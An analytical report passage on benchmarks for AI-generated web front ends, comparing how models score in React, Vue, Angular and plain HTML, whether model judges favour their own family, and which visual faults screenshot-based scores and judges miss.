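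Lei and colleagues also compared the judge's ranking of the models with a human ranking for each type of task. Most models were in the same place in both rankings or one place apart. This makes a large bias unlikely, because a judge that gave models from its own family 20 extra points would have moved models further than that. The comparison can't rule out a bias of a few points, because a shift of one place is enough to swap first and second, and rankings don't show how far apart the models' scores are.

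The scores give some evidence that the judge doesn't strongly favor Claude Opus 4.5. The judge rated both Gemini models above it on all three repair measures, although having a reference solution for repairs leaves less room for taste. The judge also rated both Gemini models slightly higher on the design of newly generated pages, where taste matters most. Claude Opus 4.5's lead of almost nine points in meeting the specification of new pages is probably too large for a mild bias to explain, but such a bias could explain its narrow overall lead.

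A more direct test is to have judges from other companies grade the same pages, as Nukrai and colleagues did for EvoWeb. Its usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the models it grades. These are the Grades, EvoWeb's main score, for eight models under the usual judge and on average under GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM 5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B:

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Average of the three other judges | Difference |
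|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.648 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.548 | −0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.566 | −0.041 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.339 | −0.038 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.684 | 0.596 | −0.088 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.538 | −0.084 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.552 | 0.474 | −0.078 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.412 | −0.076 |

The other three judges gave every model lower scores than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but the scores of every Claude model fell less than those of every model from another company. If Sonnet 4.6 favoured its own family, the Claude models' scores should have fallen more. It ranked itself fifth, while two of the other judges ranked it third. Nukrai and colleagues conclude that there was no self-preference, and the table supports them. This doesn't rule out self-preference in WebCompass, where the judge is Claude Opus 4.5. That judge also scores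 design, while EvoWeb's mostly checks for specific results.

The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the ranking. The average Grade of these eight models was 0.579 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 0.457 with Qwen3.5 397B, but no judge reversed more than three pairs of models. A Grade therefore means little without the name of the judge, but readers can have some confidence in EvoWeb's ranking, except where models have nearly equal scores.

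Training can also fit a model to a particular grader. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with rewards that came partly from fixed checks and partly from the judge model GLM-5V-Turbo. On their own benchmark it scored 72.8, against 65.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. On Vision2Web, which has its own scoring program but shares some of WebCoder's authors, the two models were level at 62.4 and 62.5. This difference would be expected if training had partly fitted the model to the first benchmark's grading. But training raised the model's score by only 8 points on that benchmark and by 21 on Vision2Web, so most of what it learned evidently carries over to another grader. Part of the Vision2Web gain came from delivering a running project for 80.3% of the tasks instead of 48.5%, an improvement that depends little on a grader's taste. A benchmark from an unconnected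 group would be a stronger test.

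## Do models do better in React, Vue or plain HTML and JavaScript?

Vanilla code usually scores highest, by a modest margin when strong models write new pages and by a wide one when they edit existing pages. Whether React or Vue comes second depends on the model and the task. The best evidence is an experiment by Lei and colleagues, who gave four models the same 180 WebCompass tasks (60 of each type) and had them complete every task in React, in Vue and in vanilla code. These are the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 from April 2026:

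| Score | React | Vue | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation: Runnability | 79.16 | 72.85 | 79.23 |
| Generation: Spec Implementation | 71.91 | 66.99 | 71.72 |
| Generation: Design Quality | 56.78 | 58.74 | 62.59 |
| Editing: Instruction Targeting | 55.84 | 40.14 | 78.31 |
| Editing: Feature Integrity | 49.10 | 38.27 | 72.47 |
| Editing: Style Conformance | 42.24 | 30.04 | 65.37 |
| Repair: Root-Cause Targeting | 44.47 | 41.14 | 47.21 |
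| Repair: Interaction Integrity | 78.37 | 81.94 | 85.56 |
| Repair: Reference Fidelity | 63.97 | 62.85 | 64.38 |

The React sites Claude generated ran and met the specification as well as its plain HTML/JavaScript sites, but scored lower on design. The gap in editing was on Instruction Targeting, which measures whether a patch applies and changes the right code. Claude scored 22 points lower in React and 38 points lower in Vue than in plain HTML/JavaScript.

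Lei and colleagues combine the three scores for each type of task with a harmonic mean. Recalculating these means from the separate scores gives:

| Task and model | React | Vue | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation: Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| Generation: GPT-5.2 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 62.9 |
| Generation: Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 50.7 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Generation: Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 34.0 | 29.0 | 47.4 |
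| Editing: Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 71.7 |
| Editing: GPT-5.2 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 60.7 |
| Editing: Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.1 | 38.6 | 68.4 |
| Editing: Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 18.0 | 14.7 | 24.4 |

Vanilla comes first in all eight rows. For the three stronger models, its lead in generation has little to do with whether the features work. Each model's Spec Implementation score in one of the frameworks (React for Claude and GPT-5.2, Vue for Gemini) was within half a point of its vanilla score. The vanilla sites led because of better design and, except for Claude, fewer errors when they ran.

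### Is Vue the weakest?

Vue has the lowest score in six of the eight rows, but Lei and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that it consistently underperforms. Gemini 3 Pro's new sites scored 11 points higher in Vue than in React, and GPT-5.2's edits scored 2.6 points higher.

The published scores have no error bars, but another WebCompass experiment gives a rough estimate of the noise. When Gemini 3 Pro tried each vanilla editing task four times, its Instruction Targeting score averaged 74.84, while the worst attempt at each task averaged 63.45. The lowest of four draws from a normal distribution is about one standard deviation below the mean, so repeated attempts at a task seem to have a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. Averaging over 60 tasks reduces this to 1.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2. GPT-5.2's 2.6-point advantage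 in Vue may therefore be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain Gemini's 11-point gap in generation, even though generation scores vary somewhat more, or vanilla's lead in editing among the three stronger models.

This estimate covers only the variation between attempts. A different set of 60 tasks might favour a different framework, and the experiment can't show by how much.

### Why editing suffers more than repair

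The framework matters much less in repair tasks. Claude scored 62.0 in vanilla code, 59.0 in React and 57.2 in Vue, and Qwen scored 39.9, 39.3 and 33.6 in the same order. GPT-5.2 scored lowest in vanilla code, with 57.9, compared with 64.6 in React and 59.5 in Vue.

Lei and colleagues suggest that React helps with repair because its components have explicit boundaries and data flows in one direction, from a component to the components inside it. A model could then trace a fault to a small part of the code. GPT-5.2's root-cause scores fit this explanation, at 54.58 in React and 44.10 in vanilla code. Claude's don't, because its score was almost three points lower in React, and Qwen's was only one point higher. Component boundaries should also help a model find the right place for an edit, yet the frameworks do worst at editing.

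Patch size may be a better explanation, since edits are far longer than repairs. In a framework, one mistake anywhere in a long edit can stop the build, whereas in vanilla code the browser usually still displays something and the rest of the edit can earn points.

This can't fully explain the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote entire React projects that ran as well as its vanilla sites. Something specific to editing must add to the difficulty. A patch has to quote the existing code exactly, and one change to a framework project may involve several files. The starting projects may also make editing harder. WebCompass took its prototypes from existing web pages, so the React and Vue versions are presumably conversions, and converted code can be longer or messier than code written for the framework. Counting the patches that failed to apply and the projects that failed to build in each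 framework would show which of these causes matters most.

### One blog in four frameworks

React has a clearer lead in *Web-Bench*, but the evidence is thin. The benchmark has one 20-task project, a blog, for each of React, Vue, Angular and Svelte (another component framework). These are the pass@2 scores from 2025, in percent, with the best of five runs counted:

| Model | React | Vue | Angular | Svelte |
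|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Doubao 1.5, thinking | 50 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

React is first or joint first for all six models. But a single awkward requirement can produce a gap of 35 points, because the evaluator ends a project when a model fails the same task twice. Each task is worth five points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores of 65% in React and 30% in Vue mean that it completed 13 tasks in React and 6 in Vue. In its best Vue run, it failed task 7 twice and never attempted the remaining 13.

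The choice of tasks may also favour React. The designers built the React sequence around React features, including custom hooks, the Context API and portals, and the other three projects share the same tasks. A Vue developer might have chosen different tasks and put them in a different order.

*Web-Bench* also compares React and Vue through a pair of shopping projects, one in Next.js, which is built on React, and one in Nuxt, which is built on Vue. Both frameworks handle the server as well as the browser. *Web-Bench* concludes that models do better with Next.js, but its scores don't support this. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with Next.js, three other models scored higher with Nuxt, and one scored the same with both. The average was 23.3% for each framework. React's lead in the blog project may therefore have a lot to do with that particular project.

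### Rebuilding a page in another framework

Xiao and colleagues had nine models reproduce screenshots for DesignBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results from 2025 show how much a failed build can affect a visual score:

| Target framework | Pages | Failed builds | Visual similarity, all pages | Visual similarity, pages that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React | 109 | 5 | 0.808 | 0.847 |
| Vue | 118 | 3 | 0.832 | 0.854 |
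| Angular | 83 | 26 | 0.602 | 0.877 |
| Vanilla | 120 | none | 0.813 | 0.813 |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the published similarity by the share of pages that built. It assumes that failed builds were scored as zero. The weakest model's results support this assumption, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B's React pages had an average similarity of 0.088 and only 12.8% of them built.

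Claude did slightly better in Vue than in React, but two failed builds are too few to show a real difference between them. Angular's low score comes entirely from pages that didn't build. The Angular pages that did build resembled their targets at least as closely as pages in the other frameworks, perhaps because the harder pages had failed to build.

The target pages also differ across the four rows. The React, Vue and Angular pages come from popular GitHub projects and the world's 500 most visited sites, while the vanilla pages come from an existing dataset. If the vanilla pages were harder to reproduce, models would look worse at writing vanilla code than they are. This may be why vanilla came first for only one of the nine models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though Xiao and colleagues describe vanilla's similarity scores as the highest.

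To deal with this problem, Xiao and colleagues also took pages built in React, Vue, Angular and vanilla code and had the models rebuild each page in all four. The models were given only a screenshot, which doesn't reveal the original framework. The vanilla versions always rendered and had average similarity scores above 0.72. Angular versions built 60% to 70% of the time and had average scores between 0.45 and 0.55, with React and Vue in between.

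This is a fairer test, but the averages include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which seldom produced a framework project that built. In the main results, leaving it out raises the average for React from 0.656 to 0.727, level with vanilla. The model probably also accounts for much of vanilla's lead over React in the rebuilding experiment. Angular's problems were more general, since no model built more than 76% of its Angular pages in the main results.

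These tasks also make little use of what frameworks offer. DesignBench scores how a page looks, and its vanilla pages are plain HTML and CSS. React and Vue help most when a page's data changes, so a model reproducing a static image has to handle their extra syntax for little benefit.

In DesignBench's editing tasks, the judge gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.15 out of 10 for vanilla code, 8.36 for Vue, 8.18 for React and 8.02 for Angular. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored slightly higher in Vue than in React. In the repair tasks, all three models did slightly better in React, but with only 27 or 28 pages per framework, a few pages could reverse the order. The vanilla and Angular editing scores may not be comparable with the others, because GPT-4o created those tasks by translating React and Vue ones. The translated code may be tidier or simpler than the original, and so easier to edit.

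### Recovering from a failed build

The errors that stop a build differ between frameworks. In React, models often put tokens where the JSX syntax doesn't allow them. In Vue, the most common errors were missing end tags and files that ended too early, which may have happened because the model ran out of output space rather than because it made mistakes in Vue's syntax. Angular's errors more often involved imports and exports between files.

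An Angular version of the shopping cart shows how one file can break another. In Angular projects that group components into modules, a module has to list each component it contains:

```ts
@NgModule({
  declarations: [ShopComponent],  // CartComponent is missing
  imports: [CommonModule],
})
export class ShopModule {}
```

The cart's file may be correct, but the shop page that uses it won't build until somebody adds `CartComponent` to this list. A model that looks only at the cart's code can't find the mistake.

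Xiao and colleagues asked models to fix 30 web pages with build errors. The models succeeded in 53% of cases in React, 52% in Vue and 53% in Angular. These Angular errors were no harder to fix than the React or Vue ones, although about ten pages per framework is a small sample.

*Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MESCoder, a system that repairs a project while building it. MESCoder first divides the screenshot into a tree of parts. A small neural network then chooses each step: write another part, join finished parts, repair one file, repair a group of related files, or finish. A language model writes the code for each step, and a sandbox tests it and returns any errors. Li and colleagues trained only the small network and left the language models unchanged.

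With GPT-4o as the language model, these were the results in 2026:

| Framework | Builds, one attempt | Builds, MESCoder | Similarity, one attempt | Similarity, MESCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React | 97.3% | 99.1% | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| Vue | 94.9% | 97.8% | 0.769 | 0.779 |
| Angular | 71.1% | 89.2% | 0.591 | 0.661 |

Plain HTML from the same model had a similarity of 0.784. React and Vue come close, but Angular remains well below. If failed builds were Angular's only problem and counted as zero, its similarity should have risen to about 0.74 once 89.2% of the pages built. It rose only to 0.661, so the pages that built only on a later attempt evidently looked worse than those that built on the first. This supports the suspicion that harder pages fail to build more often.

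On the most complex pages, GPT-4o's Angular code built 58.4% of the time in one attempt and 83.7% with MESCoder. Angular also accounted for 52 of the 87 cases in which repeated repairs to single files made no progress. Among these cases, MESCoder eventually got 69.8% of the Angular projects to build, compared with 88.9% of the React projects and 82.4% of the Vue projects. Errors that spread over several files seem more common and harder to fix in Angular.

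The size of MESCoder's improvement is uncertain. Li and colleagues report a test set of 200 pages, but for all 18 combinations of model and framework, their one-attempt build rates match the rates DesignBench published for its full set of 310 framework pages. If they took the baseline from DesignBench, the two methods were tested on different sets of pages. The language models were also old by 2026. A current model might need less help from MESCoder, which takes about 135 seconds per page instead of 18.

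A framework can also make it easier to finish a page. *WebUIBench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B on reproducing 100 screenshots with and without Tailwind, a styling framework that replaces much of a page's CSS with short class names in the HTML. Unlike React and Vue, Tailwind has no components. With Tailwind, the share of pages with usable code rose from 47% to 92%, while average quality fell slightly, from 0.718 to 0.697.

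Lin and colleagues found Tailwind syntax errors and inconsistent mixtures of Tailwind and ordinary HTML, and they conclude that the framework remains difficult for models. The fall in quality is weak evidence for this. The 0.718 quality score can't count the 53% of pages that failed as zeros, because even perfect scores on the rest would average only 0.47. The two quality scores must therefore cover different sets of pages, and the 45 or more additional pages that succeeded with Tailwind may have been harder. Shorter code is a plausible reason for the higher success rate, because small models often repeat themselves or stop before closing their HTML tags. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may gain much less from Tailwind.

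### Which explanations hold up?

Build failures explain most of Angular's deficit in 2025, but much less of the gap between React and vanilla code in strong models. Five failed builds out of 109 can't make a large difference. In WebCompass, GPT-5.2's React sites scored 13 points lower than its vanilla sites on Runnability but matched them on specification. A site that doesn't build gets zero for specification, so complete failures were probably uncommon. Smaller faults, such as console errors or missing files, must have caused most of the Runnability gap.

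Lei and colleagues attribute Vue's low scores to its single-file components, which put an HTML-like template, JavaScript and CSS in one file. The model has to keep all three consistent and apply the right rules in each part. In the Vue cart, the template can increase the quantity with `qty++`, but code in the script block must use `qty.value++`. This is a reasonable explanation for some errors, but a vanilla page may also contain all three languages in one file. The explanation also doesn't account for Gemini 3 Pro writing much better sites in Vue than in React, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing well in Vue on DesignBench.

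*Web-Bench* emphasises training data as an explanation, since React is the most widely used of the four frameworks and models have presumably seen the most examples of it. That fits React's lead in the blog project, but it fits the rest of the order less well. Angular had more GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, than Svelte, but the six models averaged 25.8% in Angular and 31.7% in Svelte. More examples may also make results worse when many of them are out of date. Next.js has changed considerably between versions, and models that used version 7 of React Router, a library for moving between pages, often wrote code as if it still needed a package that version 6 required.

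Models also seldom write components, which further weakens the argument that components help with repair. Across DesignBench's nine models, an average of 0.24% of React pages, 5% of Vue pages and 19% of Angular pages used component-based designs. In one example, a model asked to reproduce a list of news stories in Vue repeated the same markup for every story instead of defining it once and looping over the data. Code like this has no useful boundaries to guide a later repair. The models also recognised display faults more often in vanilla pages (34% of the time) than in React (30%), Angular (23%) or Vue (22%).

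None of these explanations predicts the order for a given model. Someone choosing between React and Vue would learn more from testing the model they plan to use than from a general ranking of frameworks.

### What a controlled comparison needs

A fair test would give a model the same tasks in every framework, as WebCompass does, and describe them by what the user should see and do. Editing and repair tasks would also need starting projects that behave the same in every framework. Experienced developers could write or revise each version in the framework's usual style, and the same browser tests could confirm that all versions work before the model changes anything. Each repair task would then need an equivalent fault in every version.

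The versions should use the same styling tools, since Tailwind alone nearly doubled one model's success rate. Models should also get the same chance to read build errors and try again. A developer would rarely accept a React project without building it once, so a test that allows only one attempt may make frameworks look harder for models than they are in practice. The results should include the share of projects that built, the quality of those that did, and an average that counts the failures as zero. Without all three, readers can't easily tell a model that writes poor Angular pages from one that writes good pages but forgets to register a component.

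The test would also need many tasks. The natural method is to subtract each task's React score from its Vue score and average the differences. If these differences had a standard deviation of 25 points, 60 tasks would give a standard error of about 3.2 points, too large to establish a 5-point lead with confidence. With 600 tasks, the standard error would be about 1 point. Repeating each task several times would reduce the noise from individual attempts, but only more tasks can show whether the result holds beyond the pages in the benchmark.

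## Which visual faults do the scores miss?

Suppose a model adds a price line at the top of the vanilla shopping cart and styles the page like this:

```html
<p id="price">Mugs: $8 each</p>

<style>
  body   { background: white; }
  #total { color: white; }
  #add   { position: absolute; top: 0; left: 0; width: 160px; height: 45px; }
</style>
```

The last rule moves the "Add one" button to the top left corner, where it covers the price. The total is white on white, so a shopper sees "Total: $" with nothing after it. The page still passes the Playwright test shown earlier. The test reads the total from the DOM, where the colour makes no difference, and it can click the button because nothing covers it. A script could catch both faults, since a browser can report an element's colours and which element is on top at any point, but only if its writer included those checks.

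### Comparing a page with a target picture

Some tasks supply an image of the intended page, which a program can compare with a screenshot of the generated page. *ComUICoder* (2026), a system that rebuilds complex websites from screenshots, reports two common measures of overall visual similarity, SSIM and CLIP.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the two pictures patch by patch, usually in patches of 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results. For each pair of patches it calculates

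SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + *c*)(2σ₁₂ + *d*) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + *c*)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *d*))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and *c* and *d* are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. A patch that should contain a digit but is blank scores close to 0.

In a 1280-by-720-pixel screenshot, the missing "8" affects roughly 440 of more than 900,000 overlapping patches. Even if all of those patches scored zero, the page would score about 0.9995. The whole cart fills less than 3% of the screenshot, so the misplaced button can't lower the score much either. Yet SSIM can heavily penalize harmless differences. *ChatVis* (2025), a paper on scientific images, notes that even a more elaborate version of SSIM doesn't correct for shifts between the two images. A longer page with every line of text ten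 pixels too low could score worse than the broken cart.

The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the two screenshots. The version of CLIP in *ComUICoder* uses pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which ordinary text on a web page is illegible. The score reflects whether the page looks like a shop, but does not reliably reflect where things are or how many there are. *SVG-Score* (2026) tested this with captions for vector drawings. Reversing words such as "left" and "right" or changing the number of objects barely changed the CLIP score, while replacing the drawing with simple shapes lowered it much more. This is only indirect evidence for web pages, because the test compared pictures with captions rather than with other pictures.

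In one comparison in *DOne* (2026), 20 developers and designers chose the best of four reproductions of each of 50 real web pages. One of the four methods had a reasonable CLIP score but very low human ratings, apparently because people penalised small local faults that barely affect CLIP.

Automatic comparisons can still be useful for ranking models. In *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), people compared 400 pairs of pages, each with one page by one of eight models and one by a baseline. Eight automatic measures of appearance and animation had rank correlations between 0.667 and 0.737 with people's preferences. But a measure that can tell a close copy from a poor one can still overlook an invisible total. Si and colleagues added their block-by-block scores for text, colour and position because CLIP misses such details, but averaging makes these scores less sensitive to small faults too. If one text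 block out of fifty has the wrong colour, the average colour score falls by at most 2%.

### What a judge finds in a screenshot

Most requests come without a target picture, so benchmarks usually have a model judge rate the screenshot. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenProof*, tested how well current models do this. They damaged phone screens by changing the page's code, which told them exactly where each fault was. The main test has 2,765 screenshots, of which 607 are clean. Each judge had to draw a box around every fault, without seeing how the screen should look. The November 2026 results include:

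| Judge | Overlap, poor contrast and other general faults found | Elements that don't match the page's style found | Clean generated pages flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 49% | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 45% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| ProofJudge | 59% | 25% | 9% |

The three general models missed more than half of the general faults, the kind the cart has. Claude found the most of the three, but it also reported faults on most of the clean pages, so a benchmark that used it this way would mark down many sound pages. Sun and colleagues trained ProofJudge, a small model, on the same kinds of faults, which gives it an advantage here. On real Android screenshots from an older dataset, ProofJudge was right 73% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemini 4 Argon.

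The general models found 86% to 100% of the words broken in the middle, but only 5% to 19% of the icons from a different design system. Many of those icons look normal to anyone who doesn't know the system, so missing them may not matter much to users.

Neither strict scoring of location nor wrong labels explain the poor results. A judge that detects a fault but draws a loose box around it gets no credit, yet accepting looser boxes raised Gemini's overall score only from 0.37 to 0.43. One of the researchers also checked 481 items by hand and found 85 with wrong labels, but removing the wrong labels changed every judge's score by at most 0.01.

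A benchmark's judge can find faults more easily if its checklist specifies where to look. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues marked the faulty area with a red box, and frontier models named the defect in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. With a checklist item such as "the page shows a legible total", a judge would probably catch the white text, but it would still miss the covered price if no item mentioned it.

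The page's code can also help. When gpt-6.1-sol received both the HTML and the screenshot and had to fix whatever didn't match the rest of the page, it repaired 95% of 85 style faults, but it also changed 12% of the clean pages. From screenshots alone, it had found only about a third of the elements that were out of style, though that test used a somewhat different set of faults.

Model judges' ratings of layout also agree only loosely with people's. In *WebMMU* (2025), a model judge and people rated pages that models had built from mock-ups, and the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. They had 91% agreement on code edits, so the judge's weakness seems specific to appearance. Stronger judges have since replaced the one used in that study.

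### Does appearance lag behind function?

In Lei and colleagues' table, appearance is the lowest-scoring axis for all ten models in editing, where Style Conformance is 2 to 8 points below the next lowest score. In generation, Design Quality is the lowest score only for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The other eight models scored lower on Spec Implementation than on Design Quality, Gemini 3 Pro by eight points. The paper concludes that appearance scores lowest for all ten models in both tasks, but its table supports this only for editing.

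That doesn't show that these eight models are better at design than at function, because the harmonic mean tends to give a lower score to an axis with more items. Suppose every checklist item is worth ten points and has a 90% chance of full marks and a 10% chance of zero. An axis with two items, such as Design Quality, would average 84 out of 100. An axis with eight, such as Spec Implementation, would average only 66, because at least one zero is more likely among eight items than among two. The editing comparison is fairer in this respect, since every requested change gets a score in all three categories. But the judge there never operates the page, so it may miss more functional faults than visual ones.

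*JoyFrontBench* reports a much larger gap. These are the scores from its 2026 test set, in percent:

| Model | Visual quality (65 tasks) | Response to direct actions (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.08 | 95.06 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 73.85 | 98.77 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.31 | 92.59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.59 | 93.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.49 | 96.30 |
| Average | 70.46 | 95.31 |

Visual quality is the lowest-scoring of the eight abilities for every model, but it isn't scored on the same scale as functionality. A button that responds as specified earns full marks. For some presentation tasks, the judge compares the model's page with a reference page and gives it 1 if it is better, 0.5 if it is equally good and 0 if it is worse. The reference is demanding because reviewers had a strong model's page revised until they accepted it. A model that matched the reference every time would score 50% on these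 tasks.

The published scores don't separate the comparisons from the other visual tasks. Comparisons may well be the majority, since the 30 public problems contain 26 visual tasks and the human check on those problems covered 15 comparisons. Every ability score of every model corresponds to a whole number of successful task runs, such as 162 out of 195 for GPT-5.6 Sol's visual quality. That would be very unlikely if tasks had earned partial credit or half points. The table may instead count each run as passed or failed, in which case a tie could count as a pass or a fail.

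The differences between models are easier to interpret because all five were tested on the same tasks and references. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output responded to clicks and drags slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but scored almost 24 points lower on visual quality. A test of behaviour alone would miss that visual difference.

### ArtifactsBench: three screenshots and a checklist

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure appearance and behaviour together. Its 1,825 tasks include web applications, games, vector drawings and simulations. A program opens each result in a 1024 by 768 pixel browser window and takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction. A model judge receives the request, the model's full answer and the three screenshots, then scores each of ten checklist items from 0 to 10. Five items are about what the user sees and five are about the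 code. A language model wrote the checklists and people revised them.

To find out what the judge needs, front-end engineers scored answers by six models to 280 requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues then counted how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put two answers in the same order as the engineers:

| What the judge received | Agreement with the engineers |
|---|---|
| Three screenshots, no code | 74.94% |
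| Code only | 79.06% |
| Code and a written description of the screenshots | 81.74% |
| Code and one screenshot | 87.10% |
| Code and three screenshots | 90.95% |

Screenshots helped this judge a lot but barely helped GPT-4.1 in *WebDevJudge*, where they showed only the page as it first loads. GPT-4.1 may also have been worse at reading images. Another judge in *ArtifactsBench*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed with the engineers slightly less often with three screenshots (71.34%) than with code alone (72.41%), although a second table gives its code-only figure as 61.80%.

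The 90.95% figure measures agreement on which of two answers is better, not the share of faults the judge catches. The six models produced answers of different quality, and a judge can often pick the better one without noticing every fault in either. The ranking of models also matched one based on public votes, with a consistency of 94.4%.

In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 57.01 points out of 100, although the judge was an earlier version of the same model. Models with high visual scores also had high code scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues infer that the two abilities improve together. But the same judge gave both scores after seeing the code and the pictures, so a good impression of one may have raised the score for the other.

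### WebCoderBench: 24 measures and a survey

*WebCoderBench*, presented at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026, uses 1,572 requests that real users sent to an online service. It scores each page on 24 measures, some of which come from fixed rules and others from model judges. Six of them concern visual quality, and some of their formulas have odd effects:

- **Blank space.** A program finds the largest blank rectangle in the screenshot. If it covers *s* percent of the picture, the page scores 10√(100 − *s*). A page with a blank area of 36% gets 80 points, and one with 75% gets 50. A small cart in the middle of a white page would do badly, as would many pages that are sparse on purpose. One of the benchmark's own example requests asks for a timer with a "minimalist design".
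- **Alignment.** A program detects the edges of elements and counts those that are out of line. The score is 100 × (1 − log₂(1 + *e*/(*n* + 1))), where *e* is the number of errors and *n* the number of elements. With 3 errors among 19 elements, it is about 80.
- **Colour harmony.** This is a weighted sum of scores for hue (30%), brightness (25%), saturation (20%), variety (15%) and the balance of warm and cool colours (10%). White text on white adds no colour, so it can't clash with anything.
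- **Overall impression.** A model judge rates the screenshot, and the benchmark converts its rating *j* to 10√*j* + 20, with a maximum of 100. If the rating runs from 0 to 100, every page rated 64 or higher gets full marks, so the score can't separate a decent page from an excellent one.

The other two measures check whether cards and icons have a consistent style. Many pages have no suitable icons, and the icon measure gave a result for 4 to 195 of each language model's 1,572 pages. Of the six measures, only the overall impression is likely to reflect the cart's missing total. A separate accessibility score includes text contrast.

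*WebCoderBench* also checks whether a page has the colours and layout the user asked for, but the judge reads only the code for this. It can confirm that a style sheet contains the right shade of red, but can't easily detect that a button in that shade covers the price.

The benchmark converts each measure to standard deviations above or below the average and combines the results using weights from a survey. Participants ranked nine aspects of quality, and the researchers kept only the 141 of 899 responses that took more than two minutes. Visual quality received the lowest weight, 9.0%, and following the user's visual instructions received 9.7%. Only two of the 141 participants were designers, and their answers alone would have given visual quality a weight of 20.8%. Two people are too few to represent designers, but the overall score clearly depends on who answered the survey. GPT-5 in its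 high-effort setting ranked first overall, while GLM-4.5 had the best visual score.

### What the screenshots leave out

A page that looks fine in a desktop window can have a broken layout on a phone. *ArtifactsBench* uses a single window size. *WebCoderBench* emulates one phone, an iPhone 12 Pro, but measures only how far the page extends beyond the side of the screen. The score is 100 minus the number of excess pixels, with a minimum of zero, so a page that fits the screen's width gets 100 even if its menu covers half the text.

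Unusual window shapes may expose many more faults. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tested mobile apps in ordinary, split-screen and folded layouts. About 70% of the overlapping text, cut-off text and covered controls that its detector found were in the split-screen or folded layouts. That share depends on how often the test used each layout, and it may not hold for web pages. A web benchmark could run a similar test with little extra work by resizing the browser and retaking the same screenshots.

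A screenshot of the browser window also omits everything users must scroll to see. A window 768 pixels high shows only a fifth of a page 3,840 pixels long. A full-page screenshot includes the rest, but a judge may receive it at a reduced size that hides small faults. Sections that load only when the user scrolls to them can also appear blank in a full-page screenshot.

Other faults appear only in certain states, such as a button label that turns white on hover or an error message that pushes the checkout button off the screen. Three screenshots of one interaction are unlikely to include both. *RefCraft*'s scripts cover more of these cases because they take a screenshot of every state they reach. An agent judge that tries an invalid entry can also cover more, but with either method someone still has to decide which states are worth testing.

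The text on the page is usually too easy to fit as well. In *JoyFrontBench*, the tested model writes its own sample data, within the limits of the task, and can choose product names that fit its layout. A real shop might sell a "Hand-thrown stoneware espresso mug with bamboo lid" for $1,249.00. A grader could replace the names and prices with longer ones before taking the screenshot, then check for text that overlaps or runs out of its box.

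### Can a benchmark score taste?

When someone asks only for "a shop for my handmade mugs", the model has to choose the colours, the mood and what to leave out. Lei and colleagues expanded such requests into design documents because models answered the short versions with very different pages, and an automatic judge couldn't easily tell a creative answer from a misunderstanding. *ArtifactsBench* dealt with the same problem by rewriting requests for clarity and removing those that were still underspecified.

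Rewriting a request takes many design decisions away from the model being tested. If the document specifies a cream background and rounded cards, a model earns points for including them and may lose points for using better ideas instead. A high Design Quality score is therefore better evidence that a model styles pages carefully than that it makes good design choices of its own.

*WebCoderBench* kept 78 vague requests, and pages built from these scored higher than pages built from clear ones. The paper attributes this to vague requests having fewer details to get wrong. Keeping vague requests therefore doesn't by itself test taste, because a checklist can only include what the user asked for, and these users asked for very little.

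Another option is to use a program that predicts how attractive a web page is. According to *UI-Bench* (2025), one program's predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings on its own dataset, but such programs often do worse on other datasets. *UI-Bench* relies on experts' comparisons instead.

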